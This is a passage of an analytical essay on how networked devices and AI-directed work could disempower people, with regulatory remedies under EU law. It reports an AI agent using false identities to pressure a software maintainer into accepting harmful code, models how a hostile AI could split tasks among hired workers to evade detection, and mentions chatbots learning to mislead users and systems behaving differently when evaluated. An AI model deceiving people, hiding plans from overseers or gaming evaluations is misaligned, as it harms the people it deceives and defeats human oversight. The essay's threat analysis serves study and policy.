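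The people in Ho and colleagues' study could catch wrong movements because they knew what the task was for. Guided workers would also lose that safeguard. In AI 2027, Agent-5's designs are generations ahead of anything its workers have seen. A worker who does not understand the machine she is assembling can tell whether she has followed the instruction, but not whether the instruction was wrong or what the machine will do.

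### What it costs to refuse

During a shift, a warehouse scanner comes closer to Dennett's kind of control than anything else people commonly carry. It can send a worker to any of thousands of shelves, in any order, and detect whether she arrived. But it doesn't control how she votes or what she eats in the evening, and its control ends when she hands it back.

She can also refuse, but what she loses by refusing depends on her circumstances. A student who ignores a $10 request for a photograph loses $10, while a parent with no savings who ignores the scanner may be unable to pay the rent. Both have the same legal right to walk away, and the software may give them identical instructions, but it controls the parent more reliably. An employer can gain this kind of control without better AI when other jobs are scarce.

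Whether one person's refusal stops the task is a separate matter. The median listing on RentAHuman in February had 29 applications. Suppose the task turns out to be unpleasant, and each applicant has only a 10 per cent chance of going through with it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 95 per cent.

As with the dental prompts, the effect of many requests adds up, but these requests go to many people instead of repeatedly to one, so habituation does not reduce their effect. A requester that can reach enough people gets the task done without controlling any of them. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that AI direction might make manual workers more interchangeable, in which case the same would apply to ordinary jobs.

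The calculation changes if people do not decide independently. Nearly everyone might refuse a plainly wrong task, but the February listings give limited reason to expect that. One listing sought help with one-time passcodes, apparently to get past a login check, and drew 79 applications, though some applicants might have withdrawn after learning more. Workers can also refuse together. A strike replaces 29 separate decisions with one, so the employer can no longer move on to the next person. Striking is easier for people who share a canteen than for the workers sought on RentAHuman, who would be strangers taking single tasks in 46 countries.

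People also can't refuse what they don't know about. The scanner shows its user a shelf number but not the rule that chose it or the score that her response will change. European law now requires platforms to disclose more when software assigns work. Mehta and Deshkumar found that workers on RentAHuman had no reliable way to tell whether a person or a program was hiring them. They also describe how a requester could split a fraud between two people, paying one to open accounts and another to pose as the accounts' owner, without either learning of the other.

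Ordinary firms divide work too, and someone who packs bolts may never learn what they are for. But in most firms a manager knows, and can object, resign or talk to a journalist. If software divides the work, there may be no person who knows, and each worker could reasonably think her own part harmless.

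## How could this become a catastrophe, and where might the chain break?

Most of the harm that networked devices might do would fall on individuals, and society could still correct it. If badly designed assistants wasted an hour a day for a hundred million people, the loss would be vast, but those people could change devices, sue the makers or vote for a government that restrained them. An irreversible loss would also take away these remedies, because the people who wanted to undo it could no longer find out what had happened, act together or make anyone listen.

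The number of deaths doesn't determine whether a society can recover. A fault that killed ten thousand people in a day might leave courts, elections and engineers in place to prevent another, while a government might permanently end all organised opposition and kill hardly anyone.

Four chains of events could lead from today's devices to a catastrophe. They differ mainly in who is in control. In each chain, the step in italics looks the most likely to fail.

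| Who steers | What would have to happen |
|---|---|
| Firms | (1) People keep a device with them all day. (2) A program learns that their reliance on it pays. (3) It takes over many of their small decisions. (4) *They lose the capacity to choose otherwise.* (5) Nobody restores it. |
| A state or an intruder | (1) Many devices share the same software. (2) Someone gains command of it. (3) The devices harm, monitor or steer the people around them. (4) *The takeover outlasts its discovery.* |
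| An AI system | (1) It acquires an aim that its makers did not intend. (2) It gets hold of money, accounts or devices. (3) People carry out its instructions. (4) *None of them exposes or stops the plan.* (5) It no longer needs people. |
| Nobody | (1) AI replaces most human work. (2) Firms and governments depend less on people. (3) AI supplies most news, culture and advice. (4) *Nobody with power corrects the drift, in any country.* (5) People cannot regain their influence. |

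The catastrophe happens only if every step in the chain does. If there are five steps, and each is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent a step, it is about 3 per cent. Nobody has measured the actual probabilities, but because they multiply, one unlikely step is enough to make the whole chain unlikely.

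### Firms that profit from reliance

A firm could make its customers helpless without intending to. Suppose it trains an assistant with a score that rises whenever a subscriber comes back with another question. The assistant might learn to give answers without the reasoning behind them, because subscribers who understand the reasoning ask less often.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, one of the two forecasters of AI-directed labour, imagines a market full of such products. Sellers offer subtly addictive assistants that flatter people into using them more. Most customers come to prefer assistants that play down the dangers, and the minority who still want the truth keeps shrinking. Davidson wrote this scenario to make the best case for a view he mostly rejects, and he presents the whole piece as rough notes.

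Little evidence supports the step from influencing people's choices to destroying their capacity to choose. In experiments, walking prompts, reordered feeds and chatbots mostly had small or short-lived effects, but the participants were adults who had grown up making their own decisions. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that once AI becomes part of care, intimacy and upbringing, it could change the norms of family life and education as well as individual behaviour. No experiment has followed children for long enough to test this.

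Davidson also argues that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy those who flourish, which would work against the exploitation. That seems plausible as long as people can see the difference. People can compare a heavy drinker with sober neighbours. But if nearly everybody had used the same assistant since school, there would be few people to compare with, and people might mistake the harm for ordinary life.

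Even so, this route is more likely to harm many individuals than to cause a loss that society could not reverse. A legislature could still ban the product, a rival could sell a better one, and parents could keep it from their children. For the harm to become permanent, something else would have to block all three of these responses.

### One flaw in a million devices

Ordinary machines mostly fail one at a time. In the interview *Bruce Schneier on New Security Threats from the Internet of Things*, Schneier pointed out that cars with computers in them can all work perfectly until one day none of them works.

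Suppose a million people use insulin pumps, and each pump has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 100 pumps fail each day, give or take ten or so, and hospitals can prepare for that. Suppose instead that all the pumps run the same program and fail together on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The average is still 100 failures a day, but they come a million at a time. Twenty years could easily pass without a failure, and the safety record would look excellent. An attacker who knew about the flaw could trigger it on any day they chose.

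*Click Here to Kill Everyone* (Schneier, 2017) describes a real takeover of household devices. On 21 October 2016, someone used a large number of insecure video recorders, webcams and home routers to attack Dyn, a company that many websites depended on. Twitter, Reddit and Netflix went offline. Most owners of the devices probably didn't know, because their devices kept working.

The attacker used these devices against somebody else and did nothing to steer their owners. The case is therefore evidence that someone can gain command of many devices, but not that they can control the people who live with them. Attacks on medical devices would affect the owners directly. Schneier mentions serious security flaws that researchers found in heart implants from St. Jude Medical. Harming a patient would take much more than finding a flaw, but a patient can't take out the implant while the company fixes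 the problem.

Remote updates make such flaws easier to repair and also easier to exploit on a large scale. In 2015, Chrysler recalled 1.4 million cars to fix a software flaw, while in September 2016, Tesla sent a security update to all its Model S cars overnight. Schneier asks what new weaknesses that ability might create, since anyone who took over the update system could reach every car just as quickly. Many cheap devices can't be updated at all, so the owner of a vulnerable video recorder could fix the flaw only by replacing the recorder.

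An intruder would struggle to keep control of hacked devices after a large attack, because companies would shut down servers, owners would unplug the devices, and governments would hunt for the culprit. An attack on brakes or insulin pumps could kill thousands of people before any of this happened, which would be a catastrophe in the everyday sense. Society would probably recover, unless the attack also disabled the electricity, hospitals and communications that recovery depends on.

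A government has better prospects, because it can punish people who disconnect and order companies to cooperate. It also has less need to persuade anyone, because its police can already coerce people and the devices would help them find out whom to coerce.

Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million adults are organising opposition. A program that uses location and conversation data correctly flags 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 people who are not organisers. This list would be of little use to a government that has to prove its case in court, but a government that answers to no court could question everybody on it. The rest of the population would learn to be careful about what they said and whom they met.

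In this version, the takeover could continue even after everyone knew about it, because people might have no safe way to plan an end to it. Society might then be unable to reverse the loss. The takeover would still depend on the police officers, soldiers and engineers who run the system. They would have to keep obeying even though some of their own relatives would be on the list. If AI could do these workers' jobs, the government would no longer need their consent.

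### An AI system that needs hands

An AI system that pursued this route for its own ends would need an aim that its makers had not given it and could not easily remove. It would also need people to do physical work for it, at least at first.

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models for the British government. According to its *Incident Report*, an AI agent in a July 2026 test of computer-security skills used false identities to pressure a real software maintainer to accept harmful code. Nobody had asked the agent to do this, and the maintainer refused.

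The incident shows that an agent can deceive people to achieve a goal without being told to. The agent was trying to complete the task AISI had set, so the incident does not show that it had an aim of its own. It also does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions had also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits, although AISI found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. It is unclear how far the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people.

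The maintainer's refusal was enough in this case, but AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance stood between failure and success. A larger plan would have to get past many more people. Suppose it needs 1,000 of them, each doing a small part, and each has a 1 per cent chance of alerting someone who understands the danger and can stop it. If these chances are independent, the plan goes undetected with probability

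0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 4 in 100,000. A requester can replace a worker who refuses, but it cannot take back a warning.

The plan is much more likely to stay secret if each worker sees too little to be suspicious. If each of 1,000 workers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it, the plan goes undetected with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. Detection therefore depends on how finely the AI can divide the work, and on whether people who notice something odd have anyone competent to tell.

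The AI would have to keep the plan going until machines could take over from people. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with abundant AI labour but present-day physical technology, robots that build more robots might take about a year to double in number. Starting from 100,000 robots, it takes ten doublings to reach about 100 million. At a constant rate that is ten years. If the growth rate itself doubled after every three doublings, which Davidson and Hadshar give as the pattern for the economy as a whole, it would take

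3 × 1 + 3 × ½ + 3 × ¼ + 1 × ⅛ ≈ 5.4 years.

During those years, people who refused to build, supply or repair the robots could still stop the process. Once the robots could do all of this work themselves, a strike would achieve nothing. A hostile system that reached that point could cause a permanent loss for everyone, including the companies and governments that had built it.

### A drift that nobody directs

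Feedback loops can also form without anyone designing them. The forum post *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* argues that a program which cannot learn from its own results is less dangerous, because somebody else has to improve it and can use human judgement to do so. But the post concedes that two or more such programs can form a closed loop when people combine them.

Suppose a woman reads an alarming story on her phone and sleeps badly. Her watch registers the bad night and suggests that she stay at home. She shops online, and the shop, guessing that she is worried about burglars, shows her an advertisement for a doorbell camera. She buys one, it alerts her to every passer-by, and she sleeps worse. Four companies have each sold her something reasonable, and none of them meant to frighten her.

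How far such a loop goes depends on how much of each disturbance comes back round. If a fraction *g* returns each time, one unit of extra worry eventually grows to

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1 / (1 − *g*).

When *g* is 0.5, the worry settles at twice its initial level, and when *g* is 0.9, it settles at ten times that level. If *g* is 1 or more, the worry keeps growing until something outside the loop interrupts it, such as a friend turning off the doorbell's alerts.

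Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a whole society could get into a loop like this. As AI takes over more work, firms need people less. States funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, rather than by their citizens' labour, have little incentive to give those citizens a say. AI may also give these states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which makes it harder for people to organise and resist. Kulveit and colleagues expect the result to be global and permanent. They add that *aligning* each AI system, or making it do what its designers intend, would not be enough to prevent this.

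In this argument, people would lose their influence mainly because nobody needed their work. Networked devices would play a smaller part by delivering much of the advice, entertainment and official messages.

Jedlička also discusses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario, in which manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights slowly converge and weaken society's ability to recover. A further shock that society could have survived earlier might then cause it to collapse. Manipulation by worn devices would be one of several contributors.

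Davidson doubts that all humans could gradually lose power in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. Even if nobody earned wages, he argues, some people would still own the AI systems and receive the income from them. If somebody had solved the alignment problem, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. They would have strong selfish reasons to avoid a competition in which they would all lose everything. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

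This criticism is persuasive about the few dozen people, but they could keep control while eight billion others lost it, perhaps permanently. Davidson accepts that the same economic pressures could concentrate power in this way, even if nobody tried to seize it.

Defenders of the gradual argument also reply that people can keep formal power after losing real control. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he does not decide how the government spends them. However, English kings noticed when they were losing their powers. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II fled the country after an invasion. Their example suggests that powerful people tend to fight to keep their power, which makes it harder to believe that none of them would resist losing it gradually over many years.

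Davidson adds that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. That is less reassuring if the devices and programs people would consult also understate the problem.

### Taking the device off

The simplest objection to all four routes is that people take devices off or send them back, as some buyers of smart glasses and some volunteers in health trials have done. A firm cannot use a device to wear down someone's judgement if that person has stopped using it.

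The objection works well for glasses, but removal can be much more costly for other devices.

| Device | How to get away from it | What that may cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI glasses | Take them off | Some convenience |
| Phone | Leave it at home | Messages, maps, payments and access to a bank account |
| Warehouse scanner | Resign | Wages |
| Heart implant | Have surgery | Health, or life |
| A neighbour's doorbell camera | Move house | A home |

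Schneier said in his interview that opting out was becoming harder because people need a smartphone to take a full part in modern life and new cars come with internet connections. A neighbor's camera poses a different problem, because the person it records does not own it and cannot turn it off.

People also have to know that something is wrong. The owners of the video recorders in 2016 could have unplugged them at any time, but had no reason to. Even if some people remove a device, its operator may keep most of its influence over the population. If three in ten people give up a device and its prompts move the other seven by five percentage points, the average shift across all ten is still 3.5 points.

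### Rival devices

Sceptics can also point out that devices from competing firms push people in different directions. Suppose ten firms each push a person one unit on some question, each in a direction independent of the others. The pushes partly cancel, so the typical net push is √10, or about three units, compared with ten if all the firms pushed the same way.

This protection weakens when there are few suppliers. If all ten assistants ran on one company's AI model and shared its biases, their combined push would be ten times that of one assistant. Meta already ships about four in five AI glasses. Rival companies can also share interests even if their assistants run on different suppliers' models. Two companies whose assistants recommend different brands of shoe both gain if their users buy more shoes or stop making decisions without asking their assistants.

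Competition therefore protects best against a single firm with unusual aims. It protects less against a government that can command every supplier in the country, or an intruder who finds a flaw in a component that all the suppliers use. It may also speed up the drift that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Davidson's scenario has about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt those companies' products. Competition pushes all of them to hand more decisions to AI, because a firm that holds back loses customers to its rivals.

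### People differ, and they fight back

Jedlička mainly criticises Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In the example of the worried woman and her doorbell, they consider what raises *g* but not what lowers it. He thinks a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, workers in creative industries have gone on strike to demand protective rules on AI. Skilled professionals who lose work to AI may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

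Resistance can also begin with one person. Psychologists call the urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom *reactance*. A device that pushed its wearer too obviously could provoke reactance and lead the wearer to do the opposite. But someone who has grown attached to an assistant might defend it instead. Jedlička expects both reactions once AI enters close relationships.

Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between countries, and doubts that disempowerment would be global and permanent. He thinks that the European Union, with its tradition of regulation and social protection, may absorb the loss of jobs better than others, and that the Communist Party can control how AI spreads in China. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. These differences may be the best protection against irreversible disempowerment, because people in one country could see what had gone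 wrong in another while they could still prevent it at home.

Yet variety can shrink. Jedlička describes *lock-in*, in which early choices, some of them accidental, become hard to undo. Britain settled a dispute over railway gauges by law in 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others. A world with a handful of AI suppliers could standardise in the same way, and one supplier's flaws or leanings would then spread across borders. The American case is also somewhat reassuring, because established standards gave way when political conditions changed.

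Adaptation also takes time. People might learn over months to ignore an assistant's flattery, but they would have no time to adapt to an attack that disabled their cars' brakes. Human diversity is therefore a better defence against firms and slow drift than against an intruder.

Resistance could stop the drift towards powerlessness but still leave a country much worse off if it leads to violent conflict. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and money depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs. He argues that some of the worst disruption may come from how people react to the expected arrival of very advanced AI, perhaps before it exists.

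### Would a hostile AI need the glasses?

An AI capable of overpowering humanity probably wouldn't need anyone's smart glasses to do it. It could write emails, phone strangers and hire people through a website. The agent in AISI's test reached the maintainer using only ordinary online accounts. Sceptics can fairly conclude that the danger from a hostile AI is a weak argument against smart glasses in particular.

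But this objection makes the devices less important without making the danger any smaller. If a hostile AI can do without them, getting rid of them offers little protection. Worn devices would mainly help it direct skilled physical work, and a phone propped on a workbench could already do much of this.

One route can also make another easier. A firm might make its assistant hard to give up just to keep its subscribers. Even if it put microphones in most homes and drove its rivals out of business, its hold over the public would not be permanent, because a legislature could still break it up. But if a government with no intention of giving up power took over the firm ten years later, people would already depend on the devices, and the government would have only one supplier to command.

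## What would keep people in charge of the devices around them?

A feedback loop needs a sensor, an objective and an actuator, so people can break it by changing or disabling any of the three. A lawmaker can forbid a device to measure something, an engineer can change the program's objective, and a wearer can switch the device off. These steps are easier before people depend on the device, because afterwards both its users and the firms that profit from it have reasons to resist.

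### Limits on what devices may sense

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. The wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu has an exception for medical and safety reasons but none for consent, so a worker can't waive the protection. That seems sensible, because someone who needs her wages can't easily refuse a headset that reads her mood. The Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, so an employer may still use a sensor that detects when a driver is falling asleep.

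Outside work and education, much emotion reading remains legal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* repeats a European Commission example in which a music service detects listeners' moods and picks songs to match, while avoiding too much depressing music. Earbuds could also detect moods and choose music this way.

A program can also get round a ban on inferring emotions by predicting only how the wearer will respond. A regulator would then have to decide whether a "likely to accept" score counts as an emotion. Rosenberg suggests barring platforms from tracking users' reactions through voice, face or other biometric signals, which would make that decision matter less.

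Some lawmakers have focused on signals from the nervous system. The Scientific American opinion piece *Wearable Brain Devices Will Challenge Our Mental Privacy* describes plans to put brain sensors in watches, earbuds and headsets. Train conductors on the Beijing–Shanghai line already wear such sensors throughout the workday, and the Chinese company Entertech has collected millions of brain recordings from users of its consumer devices. The piece argues for a right to self-determination over one's own brain and mental experiences, which it calls "cognitive liberty".

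At least four American states now protect neural data. Colorado was first, in 2024, followed by California, Montana and Connecticut. Their definitions differ. California's law covers measurements of the brain and of nerves elsewhere in the body, but excludes anything a company infers from other kinds of data. Connecticut's covers only measurements of the brain and spinal cord. Colorado's applies only to data that someone uses, or intends to use, to identify a person. A wristband that reads nerve signals might therefore be covered in California but not in Connecticut. Glasses that infer attention from eye movements would fall outside both states' definitions, even if the inference revealed just as much.

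UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against non-medical use on children and warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity.

Even under strict limits on sensing, a program could still learn a lot from how people respond to it. Chollet's feed needs only clicks, and the chatbots that out-argued champion debaters had only typed replies. A service can hardly work without such responses, so other remedies change the program's objective instead of limiting what it senses.

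### Letting people set the objective

In *What worries me about AI*, Chollet proposes putting users back in control of their feeds by letting them choose what the algorithm optimises. Any widely used feed would have to show its current objectives and how they affect what the user sees, and provide simple tools for changing those objectives. It would also display the time spent on it and let the user set a daily limit, after which the algorithm would try to get them off the feed.

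The time limit is the easiest of these to build, because a program can count minutes. Chollet would also like people to be able to choose learning or personal growth as a goal. For that, the program needs a number to raise, such as lectures finished, and it will raise that number whether or not anybody learns anything. People also change their minds, and someone who sets a thirty-minute limit at breakfast may remove it at midnight. The feed could delay the change until morning, though the person may resent the delay unless they agreed to it beforehand.

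Chollet worried less about search engines than about social networks, partly because dissatisfied search engine users could easily switch to a competitor. People whose assistant holds years of their records can't switch so easily. He also thought an impersonal feed had only a fraction of the power of one that uses other people's approval and criticism. A talking assistant might express some approval and disappointment itself, so his reassurance about most products of 2018 does not obviously apply to it.

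Users cannot inspect every objective built into their devices, and some legal scholars would make the company responsible instead. Jack Balkin has proposed treating firms that hold people's data as fiduciaries with a duty of loyalty, somewhat like doctors and lawyers. A company could then breach its duty by making a sponsored suggestion that served the wearer badly, even if it had disclosed the payment. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that this duty would conflict with the one directors owe to shareholders, at least in a company that depends on advertising. Their objection is weaker when users pay for the assistant.

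### Removing the reward for changing tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, who explained why a recommender might gain by changing people's tastes, also tested a way of training against it. In outline, it works like this:

1. Engineers collect records of what people saw under earlier recommenders and what they chose.
2. They train a model on these records to predict how people's tastes would move under a recommender that nobody has released yet.
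3. They choose a baseline of acceptable change, for example the way tastes would drift if the system did not interfere.
4. They run the new recommender on simulated users and estimate how far it pulls their tastes from the baseline.
5. They train the recommender to earn engagement while paying a penalty for that distance.

In simplified form, the new score is

Σ *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ − λ Σ *d*(*u*ₜ, *b*ₜ),

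where *u*ₜ stands for the user's tastes, *x*ₜ for the item shown, *b*ₜ for the baseline tastes and *d* for the distance between the two sets of tastes. The number λ sets the price of moving someone.

In the example of the gardening videos, the total was 500 minutes if the feed left the man's tastes alone and 680 if it spent 20 days giving him a taste for political quarrels. Suppose the distance is 0 until his tastes have changed and 1 on each of the 80 days afterward. If λ is 2, changing his tastes scores 680 − 160 = 520, which is still more than 500, so the system changes them. If λ is 3, the score falls to 680 − 240 = 440, and the system leaves his tastes alone. Changing them scores less than leaving them alone once λ exceeds 2.25.

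In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, recommenders trained with such a penalty avoided the manipulative shifts and still produced engagement. But the simulated users' tastes changed according to rules the researchers had supplied. A real company would have to estimate from its records how its users' tastes change, and a system trained to raise its score may learn to cause shifts that the estimate misses. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues filtered a chatbot's training data, it learned a new way to mislead users.

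Choosing the baseline also takes judgement, because someone who has used feeds since childhood has no record of what she would have liked without them. Some changes are welcome, and a penalty on all change would hold back a music course whose pupils want to learn to like Bartók. The method lets engineers specify which changes are acceptable, but somebody has to decide that, and so far it would be the company.

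### A ban on closing the loop

In his 2023 paper, Rosenberg urges regulators, at a minimum, to consider banning platforms from "closing the loop" around users for persuasive purposes. Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), he proposes barring AI systems from using people's verbal and emotional reactions to persuade them. In his guest post for VentureBeat, he argues more broadly that conversational agents should not be allowed to form control loops around users.

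Read literally, a ban on all conversational loops would stop chatbots from holding conversations, because they couldn't respond to what people say. It would outlaw even a tutor that hears a pupil's mistake and explains the point again. A ban on every loop around a person would also outlaw insulin pumps. Limiting the ban to persuasion would allow the pumps, but it would still outlaw a program that persuades a patient to finish his antibiotics.

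A narrower rule could let a program adapt to its user for purposes she has chosen, but not for anyone who pays to influence her. The rule could also forbid companies from keeping what Rosenberg calls "persuasion profiles", which are records of which approach works best on each person. A seller's program could still answer objections, as a salesman does, but it would begin the next conversation without a record of what had worked on that person before.

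Banning only emotion tracking would do little about the persuasion researchers have measured so far. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI did not read faces or voices, and its lead over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies. If the same holds for worn devices, limiting how much a persuasive program may say could matter more than banning cameras.

He also wants agents to tell users whenever they begin promoting something for a third party. This works if the promotion has a clear beginning. But a sponsor could pay to make one restaurant slightly more likely to appear among ordinary suggestions, and then every suggestion would be partly an advertisement. If each one came with a warning, the wearer would soon stop listening to it.

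Catching a company that kept quiet would take a lot of data. Suppose payment raises the chance that the glasses suggest a certain restaurant from 50 to 55 per cent. An auditor who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, needs about

2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

suggestions with the payment and as many without. A wearer who gets three suggestions a day would need nearly three years to collect that many, and she would never see the unpaid ones for comparison. An auditor with a hundred test accounts could finish within days if the company had to supply an unsponsored version of the program.

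A program might behave differently during a test. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. Auditors would therefore also need the training records, which show which behaviour the company rewarded.

### Would European law catch a persuasive earpiece?

The AI Act already contains a ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), and it has applied since 2 February 2025. It has four conditions, all of which must hold:

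- Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Those techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- The decision causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

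*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets these words. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, so a court could interpret the Act differently.

The Commission interprets "technique" broadly, mentioning sounds masked by other sounds, touches too subtle to notice, background audio that makes people anxious, and persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, so the Act covers some cases that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation leaves out. For example, a system may learn to manipulate people because training on human feedback rewarded it, which is roughly what happened with Williams and colleagues' chatbot. But a provider that took appropriate precautions is not in breach if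 the behaviour was incidental.

One of the European Commission's examples resembles a wearable coach. A well-being chatbot built to encourage healthy habits exploits a user's weaknesses and leads him to exercise without rest or water until he has a heart attack. The ban applies if the provider could have expected this and took no precautions, even though the provider meant well.

An earpiece that had learned when its wearer is likely to give in might use this to sell them a sponsor's takeaway dinners when they are tired, or an expensive loan when they are anxious about debt. Before an election, it might also choose which true news items to read out to favour one party.

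| Condition | Dinners | Loan | Election news |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system on the market or in use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prohibited technique | Probably, as it exploits tiredness | Probably, as it exploits anxiety | Arguable, as each item is true |
| Behaviour materially distorted | Doubtful | Probably | Doubtful if the effect is small |
| Significant harm | Unlikely | Likely | Unclear |

The loan is the most likely to break the law. Article 5(1)(b) might also apply to it, since it forbids exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and the Commission counts over-indebtedness as such a situation. The Commission does not count loneliness, which it would leave to the general ban on manipulation. Its example of exploiting children is a toy that offers praise and digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing the furniture.

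The dinners probably fall outside the rule because of its harm threshold. Suppose the earpiece makes each wearer spend an extra €40 a year. With ten million wearers, the company and its sponsors take in an extra €400 million a year, but no wearer loses very much. The Commission considers how many people a practice affects, but it also writes that the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant in each case". The rule is therefore better suited to a device that seriously harms a few people than to one that slightly changes what many people do.

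The same problem arises with election news, though the loss is of a different kind. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, and treats harm to society as something that may compound them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that profiling voters for political targeting could affect citizens significantly without causing what the Act counts as significant harm. An earpiece that swayed 5% of voters might change a government and still fall outside the ban.

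The adopted AI Act covers more than Rosenberg suggested in his article for CEPA, where he complained that it touches on these issues only peripherally. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, but legislators extended it to manipulation and deception, and to effects that nobody intended. Still, he is right that the Act has no rule specifically for persuasive conversation, and its harm threshold excludes most everyday persuasion.

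A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission gives the size of the fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority. There appear to be no publicly known fines for manipulation under the Act, so how the ban applies to hard cases remains untested.

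### When an app is the boss

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, deals with feedback loops that use pay to influence people. It covers people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, and national governments had until 2 December 2026 to write it into their own laws.

Several of its rules limit what the app may sense. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), platforms may not monitor workers' private conversations, track them off duty or predict whether they will join a union. 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) reports that platforms also may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. This goes somewhat further than the AI Act because it covers the data as well as the inference.

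Other rules bar a platform from letting an algorithm fire anyone. They also require it to explain how its automated systems monitor and evaluate workers, and to consult workers' representatives before changing those systems substantially. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* adds that workers can contest significant decisions and have a human review them. The value of that review depends on how much time the platform gives the reviewer, since someone with two hundred cases a day may confirm whatever the software proposes.

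The directive also presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls her, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that these facts include automated monitoring and decision-making, whatever the contract says. A company that uses automated systems to control a courier more closely will therefore find it harder to deny her sick pay.

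The day after the deadline to implement the EU Platform Work Directive, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that four of the 27 member states had met it: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. According to 444.hu, about ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law. Germany had published no draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

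The Commission can now take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays with a different directive. Misuse of the directive may be worse than delay. In Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), the researcher Silvia Rainone warns that the Czech government might use it as cover for weakening labour protections in other sectors.

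The directive leaves out many workers who take instructions from devices, such as an ordinary warehouse employee with a scanner, because they are not platform workers. Eurofound reports that Germany has no plans to extend the rules beyond platforms. The directive may also fit poorly with websites where AI agents hire people, because its duties fall mainly on the platform, while the instructions come from whoever posts the task.

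### The case for the laws that already exist

Even if Rosenberg is right about feedback, new law may not be needed. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already bans misleading and aggressive selling, whatever technology the seller uses. An authority has to show only that a practice is likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchasing decision he would not otherwise have made. It need not show that anyone actually did, or that the harm was significant. The earpiece that sells dinners, which probably falls outside the AI Act, could therefore break consumer law quite easily.

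Other laws cover much of the rest. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that European data-protection law requires companies to use personal data fairly, and that the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Medical devices must meet their own safety rules. New rules would also burden tutors, coaches and aids for disabled people, and the effects researchers have measured so far are mostly small or short-lived. On this view, regulators should enforce existing laws and wait for evidence that those laws leave a gap.

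This argument is good for purchases but weaker for votes, beliefs and hours of attention, because consumer law mainly protects people's decisions as buyers. The average consumer is also an awkward standard for judging a device that tailors each message to one person. The Commission acknowledges this problem for the AI Act, and allows authorities to consider a specific individual when the average is hard to assess.

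The Commission has also found gaps in consumer law. A review it published in October 2024 identified problems with addictive design and manipulative interfaces, and it has since planned a Digital Fairness Act to address them. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree on any such law before it can take effect.

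### Switching it off

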